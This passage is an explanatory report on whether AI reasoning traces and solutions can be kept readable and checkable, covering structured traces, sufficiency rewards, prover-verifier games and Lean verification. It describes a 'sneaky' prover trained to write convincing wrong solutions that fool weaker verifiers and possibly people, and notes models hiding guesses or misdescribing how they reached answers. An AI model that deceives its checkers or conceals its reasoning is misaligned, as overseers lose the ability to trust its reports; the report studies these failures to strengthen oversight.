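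The table shows accuracy for the plain version first, then the structured one. HMMT is a mathematics tournament run by Harvard and MIT students. The last three tests cover common sense, code and school science.

| Test | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 30.0% → 29.0% | 57.0% → 47.7% | 68.3% → 56.7% |
| HMMT 2024 | 22.0% → 15.7% | 33.0% → 29.0% | 40.0% → 34.3% |
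| HMMT 2025 | 18.3% → 15.7% | 34.3% → 28.0% | 41.7% → 38.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | 71.9% → 67.0% | 79.2% → 76.6% | 83.1% → 80.4% |
| CodeMMLU | 70.4% → 62.8% | 88.0% → 84.1% | 92.4% → 90.2% |
| ARC-Challenge | 83.9% → 81.8% | 89.6% → 89.4% | 92.2% → 92.9% |

The structured version scored lower in 17 of these 18 comparisons. From the smallest model to the largest, the average loss shrank from 4.9 points to 1.4 on the three easier tests but grew from 3.3 to 7.0 on the competitions. Sun and colleagues describe accuracy as similar overall, which is fair for the four benchmarks in their main results. Of those four, AIME 2024 showed the largest gap, two easier mathematics tests showed almost none, and the structured models did slightly better on GPQA.

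Differences of a few points could be due to chance. Sun and colleagues retrained their smallest structured model three times with identical settings, and its accuracy on grade-school problems was 74.5%, 79.8% and 83.0%. Their main results report 84.1% for this model, higher than all three repeat runs. The main results are also higher on MATH-500 and, very slightly, on AIME 2024, so they may understate the loss of accuracy for this model. Sun and colleagues did not repeat the training of the larger models. The consistent drop in accuracy across tests and model sizes is therefore better evidence of a loss than the size of any single drop.

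A developer who starts from a finished model could lose more accuracy. The original Qwen3-8B scored 74.3% on AIME 2024, and the structured version made from it scored 67.0%. The smallest model's score fell from 46.7% to 29.3%. Sun and colleagues warn that this is not a fair test of their method, because further training on a small data set can itself damage a model already tuned with far more data. But someone who wants readable traces from an existing model would still lose that accuracy.

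### Were the structured traces easier to read?

The structured traces were usually shorter than the plain ones. In a version of the experiment with an 8-billion-parameter distilled R1, they averaged 2,626 tokens on grade-school problems, against 3,894 for plain traces. Accuracy with structured traces was between 1 and 4.5 points lower on the four tests. On AIME 2024, though, the structured traces were slightly longer than the plain ones, at 22,204 tokens. One of them would take well over an hour to read at the speed assumed earlier. The labels divide each trace into parts, but nearly all of the text is in the part that contains the working. In that part, the models stopped to reconsider about as often as the models that wrote plain traces.

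The measured gain in readability from structured traces depends on which model judges them. QwQ-32B, which belongs to the same family as the tested models, chose the structured trace in 72% of comparisons for the smallest model size. Claude Opus, from another developer, favored structured traces much less often. For the largest size, it chose the structured trace in 26% of comparisons and the plain one in 22%, and rated the other 52% equal.

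Sun and colleagues collected about 240 judgements from paid online workers, who preferred the structured trace 52.4% of the time and the plain one 46.7%, a gap that could easily be due to chance. On MATH-500 the workers preferred the plain traces, by 56% to 42%. However, workers called the structured trace clearly better in 26.4% of cases and the plain one clearly better in 10.1%.

Judges in these comparisons were told to ignore whether the mathematics was correct and to treat equations as plain text, so the comparisons measured readability, not checkability. In a second task, workers rated how well the derivation followed the stated facts and plan, and gave scores between 0.83 and 0.94 out of 1. This task is closer to checking because it requires comparing one part of a trace with another, but it doesn't require finding an error, and a derivation can faithfully follow a bad plan.

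The structure may help a checker because the list of facts lets a reader compare the model's premises with the question before reading anything else, much as the interactive displays tested by Zhou and colleagues kept the question's numbers in view. The lists also seem to affect the model's answers. When Sun and colleagues changed the numbers in the opening sections of traces that had led to right answers, the 8-billion-parameter model got between 4% and 19% of those problems wrong, depending on the test. The larger models often recovered by rereading the question and detecting the mismatch.

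The structured models also acknowledged hints more often. Sun and colleagues added a hint to each problem, a line in which "an authoritative professor" gave the answer. Among AIME 2024 problems that the 8-billion-parameter models got right only with the hint, the structured version acknowledged it 96% of the time, compared with 66% for the plain version. A safety team might accept some loss of accuracy in exchange for more disclosure, even if the traces were no easier to read.

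### Rewarding traces that contain enough to reach the answer

A developer can reward a trace's content rather than its layout. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) first trained a 3-billion-parameter model without such a reward, rewarding only right answers on each of 40 puzzle-like tasks. They then tested whether another model, GPT-4o-mini, could work out an answer from its traces.

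A trace counted as sufficient if GPT-4o-mini, shown the trace without its final answer, gave the same answer whether or not it also saw the question. A second test cut traces short to see whether the model's own answer depended on them. Training for correct answers made traces less sufficient on 17 of the 40 tasks and made the model's answers less dependent on its traces on 19. In a task about manipulating matrices, accuracy improved while the traces shrank to vague plans with no intermediate results.

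Two remedies worked. One was a small amount of fine-tuning on good traces before reinforcement learning, much like DeepSeek's cold start. The other was to reward sufficiency and dependence on the trace as well as right answers, which improved both qualities without lowering accuracy.

This is the most encouraging result on accuracy loss, but on many of the tasks, changing the trace risked little accuracy because the model didn't need it. Where the traces ended up both insufficient and unimportant, a model trained to answer with no reasoning did about as well as one that wrote traces. The model does need the trace on competition problems, where ReFIne lost the most accuracy.

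In formal logic, rewarding the steps may even raise accuracy. In *VeriLogic*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models on explicit, verifiable logical steps, so that a valid step can be rewarded even if the attempt fails. They report average improvements over strong baselines of 6.39% for Qwen3 and 5.00% for Llama-3.1 on six logic benchmarks. Logic suits this approach because it has definite rules for whether a step follows, but most of the reasoning that people want to check has no such rules.

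Yu and colleagues' test of sufficiency is also lenient, as they acknowledge. The two-sentence minibus trace that gives no working for its 47 pupils would probably pass, because GPT-4o-mini would almost certainly still answer 4 if the final 4 were deleted, whether or not it was shown the question. If the model that wrote the trace had miscounted and written 46, the trace would pass in the same way.

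## Can rewarding solutions that a weaker model can check keep them readable?

In a 2024 experiment, OpenAI rewarded a model for solving school mathematics problems in ways that a much weaker model could check. This kept the solutions readable to people, but the model gained only about half as much accuracy as when it was rewarded for right answers alone. Later work has tried related rewards on newer models, but mostly with language models rather than people as the judges.

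GPT-4o-mini, which judged whether traces were sufficient for Yu and colleagues, can fill in many gaps itself. A weaker model can fill in fewer, so a solution that convinces it should have to show more of its working. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. They hoped that a small model could stand in for a person, since it is cheaper than a human checker and researchers can choose how much weaker it is than the model writing the solutions.

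### Rewarding only right answers

For their baseline, Kirchner and colleagues took a model from the GPT-4 family that OpenAI had lightly fine-tuned on mathematical text, including derivations written by people. They gave it problems from GSM8K and about 100,000 similar ones written by ChatGPT, and rewarded it only for right answers.

Accuracy rose, but the solutions grew longer because the model began solving each problem in several ways. Later in training, the solutions became largely unintelligible, though they still ended with the right answer. At about 8,000 training steps, they reached the maximum length and accuracy dropped sharply. Kirchner and colleagues used PPO with a low penalty, so choosing PPO over GRPO isn't enough to keep solutions short.

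They then asked 75 contractors to judge solutions from the start of training, step 3,000 and step 7,000. Each contractor saw equal numbers of right and wrong solutions and had 45 seconds for each, with no calculator or scratch paper. The instructions were to judge the whole solution, be lenient about language, and guess if time ran out. The study, which also covered the models described below, collected 15,983 judgements.

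The contractors could reliably tell right solutions from wrong ones at the start, but became slower and less accurate as training went on. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), they made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimised solutions. Kirchner and colleagues plot the contractors' accuracy on a scale from 65% to 85% but don't state the values. If errors nearly doubled within that range, accuracy must have started at about 81–85% and fallen to about 65–73%.

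Part of this drop may come from how the study was scored. Kirchner and colleagues sorted solutions into right and wrong by the final answer alone, so a contractor who rejected a garbled solution because the argument made no sense would apparently have been marked wrong if its answer happened to be right. The time limit also matters, because a person reading 240 words a minute can read only 180 words in 45 seconds. A longer solution is harder to judge in that time even if it is clear. The study doesn't separate the effect of length from that of disorder.

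The model may also have stopped making obvious mistakes, leaving errors that are harder to spot however the solution is written. Human accuracy did fall most on problems that the model couldn't reliably solve.

### Completeness and soundness

Kirchner and colleagues wanted solutions that a weak checker would accept when they were right and reject when they were wrong, even if another model had written them to deceive. They call the model that writes solutions the prover and the model that checks them the verifier, and they define checkability by two properties:

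$$\text{Completeness: for every problem } x, \quad \text{correct}(x, \pi(x)) = 1 \;\text{ and }\; v(x, \pi(x)) = 1$$

$$\text{Soundness: for every } x \text{ and every } \pi', \quad \text{correct}(x, \pi'(x)) = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; v(x, \pi'(x)) = 0$$

Here π(x) is the prover's solution to problem x. The function "correct" is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise, and v is 1 if the verifier accepts the solution and 0 otherwise. The symbol π′ stands for any other prover of the same kind, including one trying to cheat.

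A verifier needs to be sound without raising many false alarms, since it could be sound just by rejecting everything, or avoid false alarms just by accepting everything. Soundness is also a stricter test than the error-finding experiments described earlier, because nobody in those experiments had trained a model to make its mistakes convincing.

This definition of completeness also requires the prover to solve every problem. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, object that this confuses accuracy with checkability, since a model can fail some problems and still give checkable solutions to the rest. They require only that the verifier accept the prover's solution whenever its answer is right. Their definition fits the ordinary meaning of checkability better, and it lets us ask how much accuracy a model loses when its solutions must be checkable.

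No real model has either property perfectly, so Kirchner and colleagues measured how often the prover was right, how well the verifier recognised the prover's correct solutions, and how hard the verifier was to fool.

### The prover and the verifier

The training repeats the same steps in each round:

1. The verifier learns to score right solutions above wrong ones for the same problem. In the main runs, its pretraining had used about a thousandth of the computing power that went into the prover's.
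2. The prover learns to play two roles, depending on its instructions. In the helpful role, it earns reward for right solutions that the verifier finds convincing. In the deceptive role, which Kirchner and colleagues call "sneaky", it earns reward for convincing wrong ones.
3. The round ends when the deceptive role's wrong solutions score as highly as the helpful role's right ones. Solutions from both roles go into the next verifier's training data.

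Both models then return to their original state, and only the verifier's training data changes from round to round. The next verifier trains on examples of the trick that fooled the last one, so that trick is unlikely to work again, and the model in the deceptive role has to find another.

Kirchner and colleagues support this design with a proof. In it, the verifier commits to a way of scoring solutions, and the prover then responds as well as possible in each role. If the verifier gave any credit to a wrong solution, the prover would use it in its deceptive role, and the verifier would lose for scoring it too highly. In a stable outcome, the verifier therefore accepts no wrong solution. The proof assumes that the prover can produce any solution and that training finds the best one, so it explains the design but doesn't guarantee that training real models will work.

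### How the reward treats three solutions

The reward that worked best compares a solution's score with the average for other solutions to the same problem in the same role. If V is the verifier's score and V′ is that score minus the average, the reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the answer suits the role} \\ -V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the answer does not suit the role} \\ -1 & \text{if } V' \le 0 \end{cases}$$

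The model is meant to give a right answer in the helpful role and a wrong answer in the deceptive one. Suppose it writes three solutions to the minibus problem, and the verifier scores them 2.0, 1.0 and −1.5, for an average of 0.5. The table shows the reward each solution would get in each role.

| Solution | Final answer | V | V′ | Helpful role | Deceptive role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts 47 pupils, divides by 12 and rounds 3.9 up to 4 | Right | 2.0 | +1.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 |
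| Does the same but rounds 3.9 down to 3 | Wrong | 1.0 | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Checks the count again and again for three pages, then answers 4 | Right | −1.5 | −2.0 | −1 | −1 |

An outcome reward would give the first and third solutions the same score. This reward strongly favours the first, and in the helpful role it even ranks the rambling correct solution below the tidy wrong one (−1 against −0.5). Kirchner and colleagues deliberately gave convincingness this priority because it made training work better. It is probably also one reason the model lost accuracy, since a correct answer is not rewarded unless the verifier scores it as more convincing than average.

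Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that seemed fairer. In the helpful role, a right solution earned the verifier's score and a wrong one earned −2, so the three solutions above would earn 2.0, −2 and −1.5. Training went worse under this reward. They suspect that the two roles quickly developed different styles, which let the verifier learn which role had written a solution instead of whether it was right. To test this, they trained a very small classifier to tell the roles apart. It succeeded throughout training under the fairer-looking reward. Under the other reward, it was nearly perfect by the end of the first round but about as good as guessing in the last.

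Both rewards still depend on whether a solution's final answer is correct, so the verifier would be trained to accept the faulty minibus trace.

### The legibility tax

From round to round, the helpful role's solutions became more accurate, and the contractors judged them faster and more accurately. By the end, the contractors judged these solutions as accurately as the starting model's, so the training had avoided the damage that the outcome reward caused but hadn't made solutions easier to judge than at the start.

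In one of OpenAI's examples, Aliya is three years old, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. The problem is to find the father's age. The starting model solved this in two lines of arithmetic. After five rounds of training, the model restated each fact from the question before using it. This made the solution longer, so the training didn't simply favour brevity.

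The model ended up less accurate than the one rewarded only for right answers, a loss called the legibility tax. OpenAI says the method kept half of the improvement that came from rewarding only right answers. Kim and Lee put the final accuracies at about 60% for the checkable model and 80% for the other, which makes the tax about 20 percentage points. If both accounts are right, the starting model solved about 40% of the problems.

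Kirchner and colleagues think this may overstate how much accuracy is lost by keeping solutions readable. Their model had to solve the problem and explain it in the same text, and separating the two tasks might preserve more accuracy. They could also have stopped training the baseline earlier, when its solutions were less accurate but still readable, though they knew of no principled way to choose when. The fairest comparison would use two equally accurate models, one from each kind of training.

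### How hard was it to fool the verifier?

Kirchner and colleagues trained new deceptive provers to attack the verifiers, using three different rewards. The attacks generally took longer to succeed against verifiers from later rounds. After the first round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps against a verifier a hundredth of the prover's size. Two of the three attacks could still succeed against a verifier a thousandth of the prover's size until the fourth round.

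The deceptive solutions changed too. An early one, about how many glasses of lemonade were left after a sale, rambled about the meaning of the word "lemonade" and the families of women who sell it. A later one was about two flatmates sharing the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, where a gallon of paint costs $50 and covers 400 square feet. It added the areas correctly, then gave 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875. Rounding up gave four gallons instead of three, so each flatmate paid $100 instead of $75. The rest of the solution was sound, and a hurried reader could easily miss the division error.

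The evidence on whether deceptive solutions fool people is poor. It comes from a pilot study in which ten contractors had a minute to check each solution, and their accuracy on the deceptive ones fell from round to round. But they saw the rounds in order over about a month, and Kirchner and colleagues suspect that practice or fatigue affected the results. Fatigue alone could have caused the fall, and practice could have hidden a larger one. The main study, with 75 contractors, included no solutions from the deceptive role, so it doesn't test whether such solutions fool people.

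Kirchner and colleagues take the fall as a sign that what is hard for a small model to judge is also hard for a person, which is what the method needs. But if the fall was real, it also means that the training made the model better at fooling people when instructed to do so. The verifiers became harder to fool over the same training, but unlike people, they were retrained in every round.

### Verifiers of the wrong size

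The method worked similarly with verifiers pretrained with between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's compute. It failed outside that range.

When the verifier was a ten-thousandth of the prover's size, training became unstable and the solutions were inaccurate and hard to read. On a problem about the age of Shawna's father, where the correct answer is 45 years, one prover trained this way repeatedly wrote that it would introduce "useful concepts" and "useful notations", then concluded that someone had paid 385 dollars. A verifier this weak may be unable to judge mathematics at all, in which case the prover would learn whatever wording the verifier scores highly.

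When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover's solutions were accurate but hard to read, and the verifier didn't become more robust in later rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself. They acknowledge that better training settings might have improved the results in either case. The human results for the equal-sized verifier come from the flawed pilot.

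These failures matter because nobody knows which size of verifier best represents a person. A developer would have to find a workable size by trial and error, with people checking the results, and might have to repeat this for each new model and subject.

### From school problems to long traces

GSM8K is now an easy test. Before any further training, the small Llama model that Park and colleagues used solved about as much of it as OpenAI's model did after training only for right answers. On harder questions, a small verifier may lack the knowledge to judge a solution, no matter how clearly the prover explains it. Roytburg and colleagues suspected this of their small models in graduate-level science.

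OpenAI's solutions were also only a few sentences long. In 45 seconds, a contractor who can read 180 words in that time would get through about a twentieth of an average trace in the collection by He and colleagues. The experiment doesn't show whether a verifier's reward would keep traces of that length clear.

More time might also have changed the result. A patient reader could work through some solutions that the contractors couldn't in 45 seconds, so the outcome reward might do less harm when a careful engineer is checking. But a careful engineer reading a long trace is also short of time.

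Training needs the right answer to every problem, both to label the verifier's examples and to reward the prover. These answers are easy to get for competition mathematics but not for a medical diagnosis or a research plan. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a model trained on subjects with known answers might still write checkable solutions in others, but they trained on only one set of problems and didn't test this.

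Rewarding checkable solutions could reduce accuracy more on hard problems. A small verifier may well give a lower score to a solution that contains three abandoned approaches, so the reward would discourage the model from writing them down. The model loses little by leaving them out on a school problem, but it may need those attempts to find the answer to a competition problem. The structured traces that Sun and colleagues tested lowered accuracy most on competition problems.

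OpenAI's model also wrote its solutions without a separate reasoning trace. Applying the reward to a reasoning model's trace would train the model to make its private reasoning look convincing. Kirchner and colleagues warn that any such pressure may limit performance and encourage a model to hide its intentions. They suggest leaving the trace alone and training a second model to write the explanation.

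### Attempts to reduce the tax

Kim and Lee tried that suggestion and repeated the original kind of training for comparison. They used Llama-2-7b-chat, an older seven-billion-parameter model, as the prover and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model as the verifier. The table shows accuracy on 1,024 test problems from an expanded version of GSM8K.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 9.6% |
| Reward for right answers only | 57.0% |
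| Original prover-verifier training | 22.3% |
| Separate model rewrites the solution | 56.9% |

The original method kept only about a quarter of the improvement, a loss of almost 35 points, compared with half in OpenAI's experiment. The figure is a rough guide at best because Kim and Lee changed several details of the method. They also stopped it after four rounds because the deceptive role could no longer catch up, while their own method ran for eight. Their verifier had about a fifth as many parameters as the prover, a much smaller gap than in OpenAI's main runs. They point out that the prover had no chance to reason before writing its explanation, which may have caused much of the loss.

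The separate rewriter almost eliminated the tax, as expected, since it was rewarded for keeping the solver's answer and did so 99.8% of the time. It is much less certain that its solutions are easier to check. Kim and Lee didn't test them on people, and one of their examples is worrying. The problem is to find the total number of books a library lends over two days if it lends 42 on the first and three times as many on the second. Before training, the rewriter's solution included the line 42 + 126 = 168. After eight rounds, it gave the 42, calculated that 3 × 42 = 126, and then gave 168 without showing the addition.

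The deceptive version, after the same training, wrote the same two steps and gave 126 as the answer. The working in the two solutions is essentially the same, so a reader has to do the missing step to find out which answer is right. That is easy here, but in a harder problem the missing step could be the one that most needs checking. This example shows that a solution can satisfy a weak verifier without showing all the working, though a single example can't show how often this happens.

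Yu and colleagues avoided the tax by also rewarding traces that pass their sufficiency test:

$$r = r_{\text{answer}} + \alpha \, r_{\text{sufficient}}$$

The best weight Yu and colleagues found was α = 1. At that weight, a wrong answer after a sufficient trace can earn as much reward as a right answer after an insufficient one, yet accuracy stayed about level with training on answers alone. A model could raise its sufficiency score by copying the question into its trace, so they also ran a stricter test that removed any restatement of the question. Sufficiency still improved, though only as judged by a strong model.

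Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) report the most relevant numbers for current reasoning models in *Monitorability Is Trainable*. They first trained gpt-oss-120B to write shorter traces, which made the traces less complete and less clear. Then they tried to reverse these effects with a reward that uses no verifier. The model writes several traces for each question, and a trace gets a higher reward if the output that followed it is more probable given that trace than given the others. The training focuses on the least informative traces and limits how much the model's outputs can change for a given trace.

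GPT-5.6-Luna, another language model, scored the traces for legibility and coverage, and Anwar and colleagues combined the two scores into one from 0 to 4. The table shows the results for the model trained the most in brevity, under the looser of two limits on change. MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning across many subjects.

| Test | Score before shortening | Score after shortening | Loss recovered | Token savings kept |
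|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 3.79 | 3.48 | 56.3% | 80.2% |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.96 | 3.87 | 42.4% | 82.2% |
| AIME | 3.87 | 3.63 | 23.6% | 72.5% |

Accuracy stayed the same or improved on MMLU-Pro and AIME, but the traces got longer. The training problems came from GPQA, and readability recovered least on AIME, where long reasoning matters most. The original losses in readability were also small. On GPQA Diamond, recovering 56.3% of the loss means raising the score from 3.48 to about 3.66, and nobody has shown that a person would notice the difference.

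*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) addresses the need for known answers. DeepSeek trained a verifier to find faults in proofs, something it had not done for R1-Zero. It used the verifier to reward the model that writes the proofs, and alternated between improving the verifier and improving that model. Checking the verifier's criticisms reduced its false alarms. DeepSeek then used more computing power to label harder-to-verify proofs without human annotators.

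This reward depends on a proof's reasoning, so unlike OpenAI's reward, it could penalise a proof that reaches a true conclusion by a false step. But DeepSeek aimed for correct proofs rather than proofs that a weaker reader could follow. The finished model both writes and checks proofs, which is closer to OpenAI's setup where the verifier was the same size as the model writing the solutions. That setup produced accurate solutions that were hard to read.

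## Should people check the trace itself or a solution written from it?

People who only need to know whether an answer is right are usually better off checking a separate written solution, because a valid argument supports its conclusion no matter how the model found it. Finding out how the model reached the answer still requires looking at the trace.

### Reason first, explain afterwards

Kirchner and colleagues suggested leaving the trace as it is and training a second model to write the explanation. The first model, the solver, could then write as many false starts as it needed, and none of them would have to appear in the explanation.

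They compare a legible output to the written opinion a court publishes to explain and support its decision. A lawyer can test the opinion against the law without hearing the judges deliberate. But a losing party who suspects that someone bribed a judge will learn little from the opinion.

DeepSeek used a version of this arrangement for R1's training examples, with a rule that the clean solution must not add steps missing from the trace. Without that rule, the writer could fill a gap in the reasoning, and the reader would be checking the writer's argument instead of the solver's. The rule doesn't prevent harmful omissions, though. A clean solution has to leave out most of a long trace, and the omitted parts may include expressions of doubt.

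### A guess that a clean solution hides

Suppose a model has to mark five points on a circle, join every pair with a straight line, and count the regions inside the circle. The table shows a trace and two solutions that someone might write from it.

| Text | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Trace | One point gives 1 region, two give 2, three give 4 and four give 8. It seems to double. I can't see why, but then five would give 16. |
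| Clean solution | Each new point doubles the number of regions. Four points give 8, so five give 16. |
| Solution with a new argument | Start with 1 region. Each line adds one region, and each crossing adds another. Five points give 10 lines and 5 crossings, so there are 1 + 10 + 5 = 16 regions. |

The answer is 16, but the doubling rule is false, because six points give at most 31 regions, not 32. The clean solution follows DeepSeek's rule, since it adds no step to the trace. It only drops "seems" and "I can't see why", which turns a guess into a stated fact. A careful reader would ask why the number doubles, but would need the trace to find out that the model had no reason.

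The last solution proves the answer, although its argument was not part of the model's reasoning. Anyone who just needs the number can rely on it. But it would mislead someone deciding whether to trust the model with six points, because it suggests the model used a method that works. DeepSeek's rule would forbid this solution, the only one of the three with a sound argument.

Kirchner and colleagues argue that when the stakes are high, knowing that a solution is correct matters more than understanding how the model reasoned. This argument is convincing for an engineer checking a load calculation, but less convincing for a safety team that suspects a model of reaching acceptable results by unacceptable means, because a correct solution wouldn't confirm or rule out that suspicion.

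The trace shows the guess only because the model wrote it down. In the earlier example about primes, the model copied an answer and described a count that it never did, so reading its trace would not have revealed the copying. A guess written in the trace is therefore fairly good evidence that the model guessed, but the absence of one is only weak evidence that it didn't.

### Should developers polish the traces?

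The main argument for leaving traces alone is that rewarding their appearance may make them less informative, as Kirchner and colleagues warned.

The circle problem shows how this could happen. Suppose a developer rewards traces that a grader finds confident and orderly. The trace above loses reward for "I can't see why". The model can regain it by finding a proof or, much more easily, by guessing without admitting it. A grader that can't tell these apart will reward both, and a trace that hides a guess will look better while giving the reader less information.

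Kirchner and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer a separate solution, but their experiment didn't test it. Two other studies provide some evidence against the strongest version of the claim, that any pressure does harm. The models that Sun and colleagues rewarded for structured traces acknowledged hints more often than the plain models did, and the reward that Yu and colleagues added made traces more complete. The effect probably depends on what the developer rewards. For example, a model can keep to one language without leaving anything out, but it can easily sound more confident by no longer mentioning its doubts.

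An outcome reward also shapes the text of an unpolished trace. For example, o3's use of words such as "watchers" shifted during training that wasn't intended to change its vocabulary.

The argument for polishing traces is that people read them, which is largely why DeepSeek gave R1's traces a conversational style. A safety team also gains little from an informative trace that nobody on the team can follow.

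A developer can meet much of this need by rewriting a copy of the trace after the model has finished and keeping the original. Rewriting doesn't change how the model reasons unless the developer later trains it on the rewritten copies, as DeepSeek did with R1's cold-start examples. But the copy can't recover steps the model never wrote down, and rewriting can introduce mistakes. Summaries have also made people trust a model more without helping them solve more problems.

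Separating the solution from the trace also moves the training pressure to the solution, and a developer still has to choose what to reward there. In one version of an experiment, Kirchner and colleagues rewarded a model only for solutions that the verifier scored highly, whether or not the answers were right. They ended each round of training when the model's accuracy fell below 20%. Later verifiers, retrained on these solutions, generally took longer to exploit, and some lasted all 8,000 training steps. But in a pilot study that they consider flawed, Kirchner and colleagues found no significant change in how well people judged the solutions. A model that writes solutions for people therefore needs to be rewarded for something besides being convincing, such as reaching the right answer or agreeing with the trace.

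### How researchers rewrote AI-found proofs in 2026

Mathematics and theoretical computer science now offer a practical test of writing a separate text for readers. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 712 papers containing its models' results, and readers complained that they were badly written. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow answered the complaints by pointing out that people's early drafts are often no clearer.

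Fortnow recalls spending many hours as a graduate student on a handwritten manuscript by Johan Håstad, until every step seemed to check out. When Fortnow's adviser then asked for the intuition behind the proof, Fortnow "had nothing". Checking every line had shown that the proof was correct but not why it worked. Fortnow also repeats a remark by Noam Nisan, another computer scientist, that a badly written proof can teach a reader more because the reader has to work out the details. Fortnow grants that Nisan may be right but doesn't think this excuses bad writing.

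Later that month, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a refutation of the exponential time hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a list of simple logical conditions can all be true at once. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) is labeled "Primarily AI-generated text" and "Human understanding: some parts" on its web page.

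Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted their own proofs within two days of the announcement, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Both aimed for a simple proof rather than the fastest possible algorithm. Fortnow advises anyone who wants to understand the result to start with O'Donnell's version rather than either company's paper.

Another case concerns 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. For a list of n numbers, the obvious method takes time proportional to n², and researchers had long assumed that no method could do much better. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Williams, 2026), written with Josh Alman, lowers the exponent to 1.9992. An internal Anthropic model found the original proof, which was hard for non-experts to read. The model devised parts that it could have cited from earlier work,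 used unnecessary algebraic language, and gave only an algorithm that relies on random choices. Williams and Alman fixed these problems, explained the earlier research, and made the algorithm deterministic.

A writer who followed DeepSeek's rule could not have made that last change, because the model's proof contained no deterministic algorithm. The rewritten argument is better partly because it departs from the original. Departing from it is worthwhile in mathematics, where readers mainly want to know whether and why a theorem is true, but would be a mistake in an investigation of how the model found the proof.

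These cases are encouraging for the proposal by Kirchner and colleagues, but they don't test all of it. The researchers started from finished proofs, not raw traces with hundreds of abandoned attempts. They were also experts in the field, whereas a developer who wanted a readable solution to every question would have to use a second model to write it.

### When a machine checks the steps

A machine can check the individual steps if someone writes the proof in a formal language. Lean, a widely used proof assistant, accepts a proof only if each step follows from its rules and from what came before.

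The most extreme example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the pattern of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude and released it in November 2026. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that there was no paper, only a four-page note and the Lean source code. The code is 17 million lines long, and reading it at one line a second without stopping would take about 197 days.

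*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors and that an independently written checker accepted the full proof in about 28 minutes. This clearly shows that a proof doesn't have to be readable to be checkable.

People still had to check that the code proved the right claim. Suppose someone formalises the minibus problem but writes that pupils go on the trip if their number is divisible by 3 *and* 5. Only six pupils would then qualify, and Lean would accept a valid proof that the school needs one minibus, even though that proof solves the wrong problem.

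For the Riemann hypothesis, this danger was small. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that the formal statement was already part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and that experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted it. Two independent tools then confirmed that Alpöge's 17 million lines of code prove exactly that statement, so people had to vet only the statement.

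The formal statement can also differ from the claim in the accompanying paper. OpenAI's Lean proof about 3-SAT gives a slightly weaker bound than its paper does. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, checked the formal statement and found that it correctly expresses the intended result and that its bound is still enough to refute the hypothesis. The printed argument may differ from the formal one too. Anthropic's paper, as quoted in Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), says that AI models compared its Lean proof with the printed proof, without a mechanical check. Lean's check establishes that the theorem is true, but the printed proof may still contain a mistake.

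Reading also turns up things that a proof checker wouldn't report. Szeider worked out from the parameters in OpenAI's paper that the algorithm behind its main bound just tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses. No computer could store such an input. The paper doesn't give this number. The theorem is still true, but anyone hoping for a faster program needs to know about the limit.

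### Translating ordinary reasoning into a checkable form

Most reasoning is not written in Lean, and much of it would be hard to formalise completely. In *VeryTrace*, Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues (2026) tried a compromise in which a program checks what it can and a language model judges the rest.

A language model first reads only the question and lists its facts, assumptions, constraints and goal. It then reads the reasoning too and translates it into small steps of four kinds: assumptions, calculations, deductions and a conclusion. Each step must name the earlier facts or steps it relies on. A program checks that those premises come earlier, reruns the calculations, and tests any constraint that the translator expressed as a formula. A language model judges the remaining constraints and deductions. If a check fails, the original model gets a description of the error and tries again,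 up to five times.

The table shows results for Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking, a reasoning model that also did all the translating and judging. In the rival method, the model writes and answers questions about its own draft.

| Task | Model alone | Rival method | VeryTrace |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 83.3% | 86.7% | 90.0% |
| Planning a robot's route | 60.3% | 70.0% | 89.3% |
| Working out family relationships | 36.0% | 70.3% | 70.0% |

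The gain on AIME is only two problems out of 30, while the gain in route planning is much larger and is based on 300 trials. VeryTrace did no better than the rival method on family relationships, where the program could rerun fewer than 3% of the calculation steps and a language model had to judge the rest. Two weaker models improved more on AIME, but they received feedback from the stronger Qwen model, so their gains can't be attributed to the translation alone.

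Mechanical checks seem to help. When Zhong and colleagues replaced them with a language model's judgements, accuracy fell from 90.0% to 83.3% on AIME and from 82% to 77% on the largest planning problems, though it rose by a point on the smallest.

The translation is the weakest step. In the minibus trace, the model miscounted the multiples of 15 as 7. A good translator would write this step as a calculation, 100 divided by 15 and rounded down, and the program would get 6 and report the mismatch. A careless translator might write "multiples of 15 = 7", which leaves nothing to recalculate, so the error would pass. An overly helpful one might write 6 and correct the rest, and the program would accept reasoning the model never wrote.

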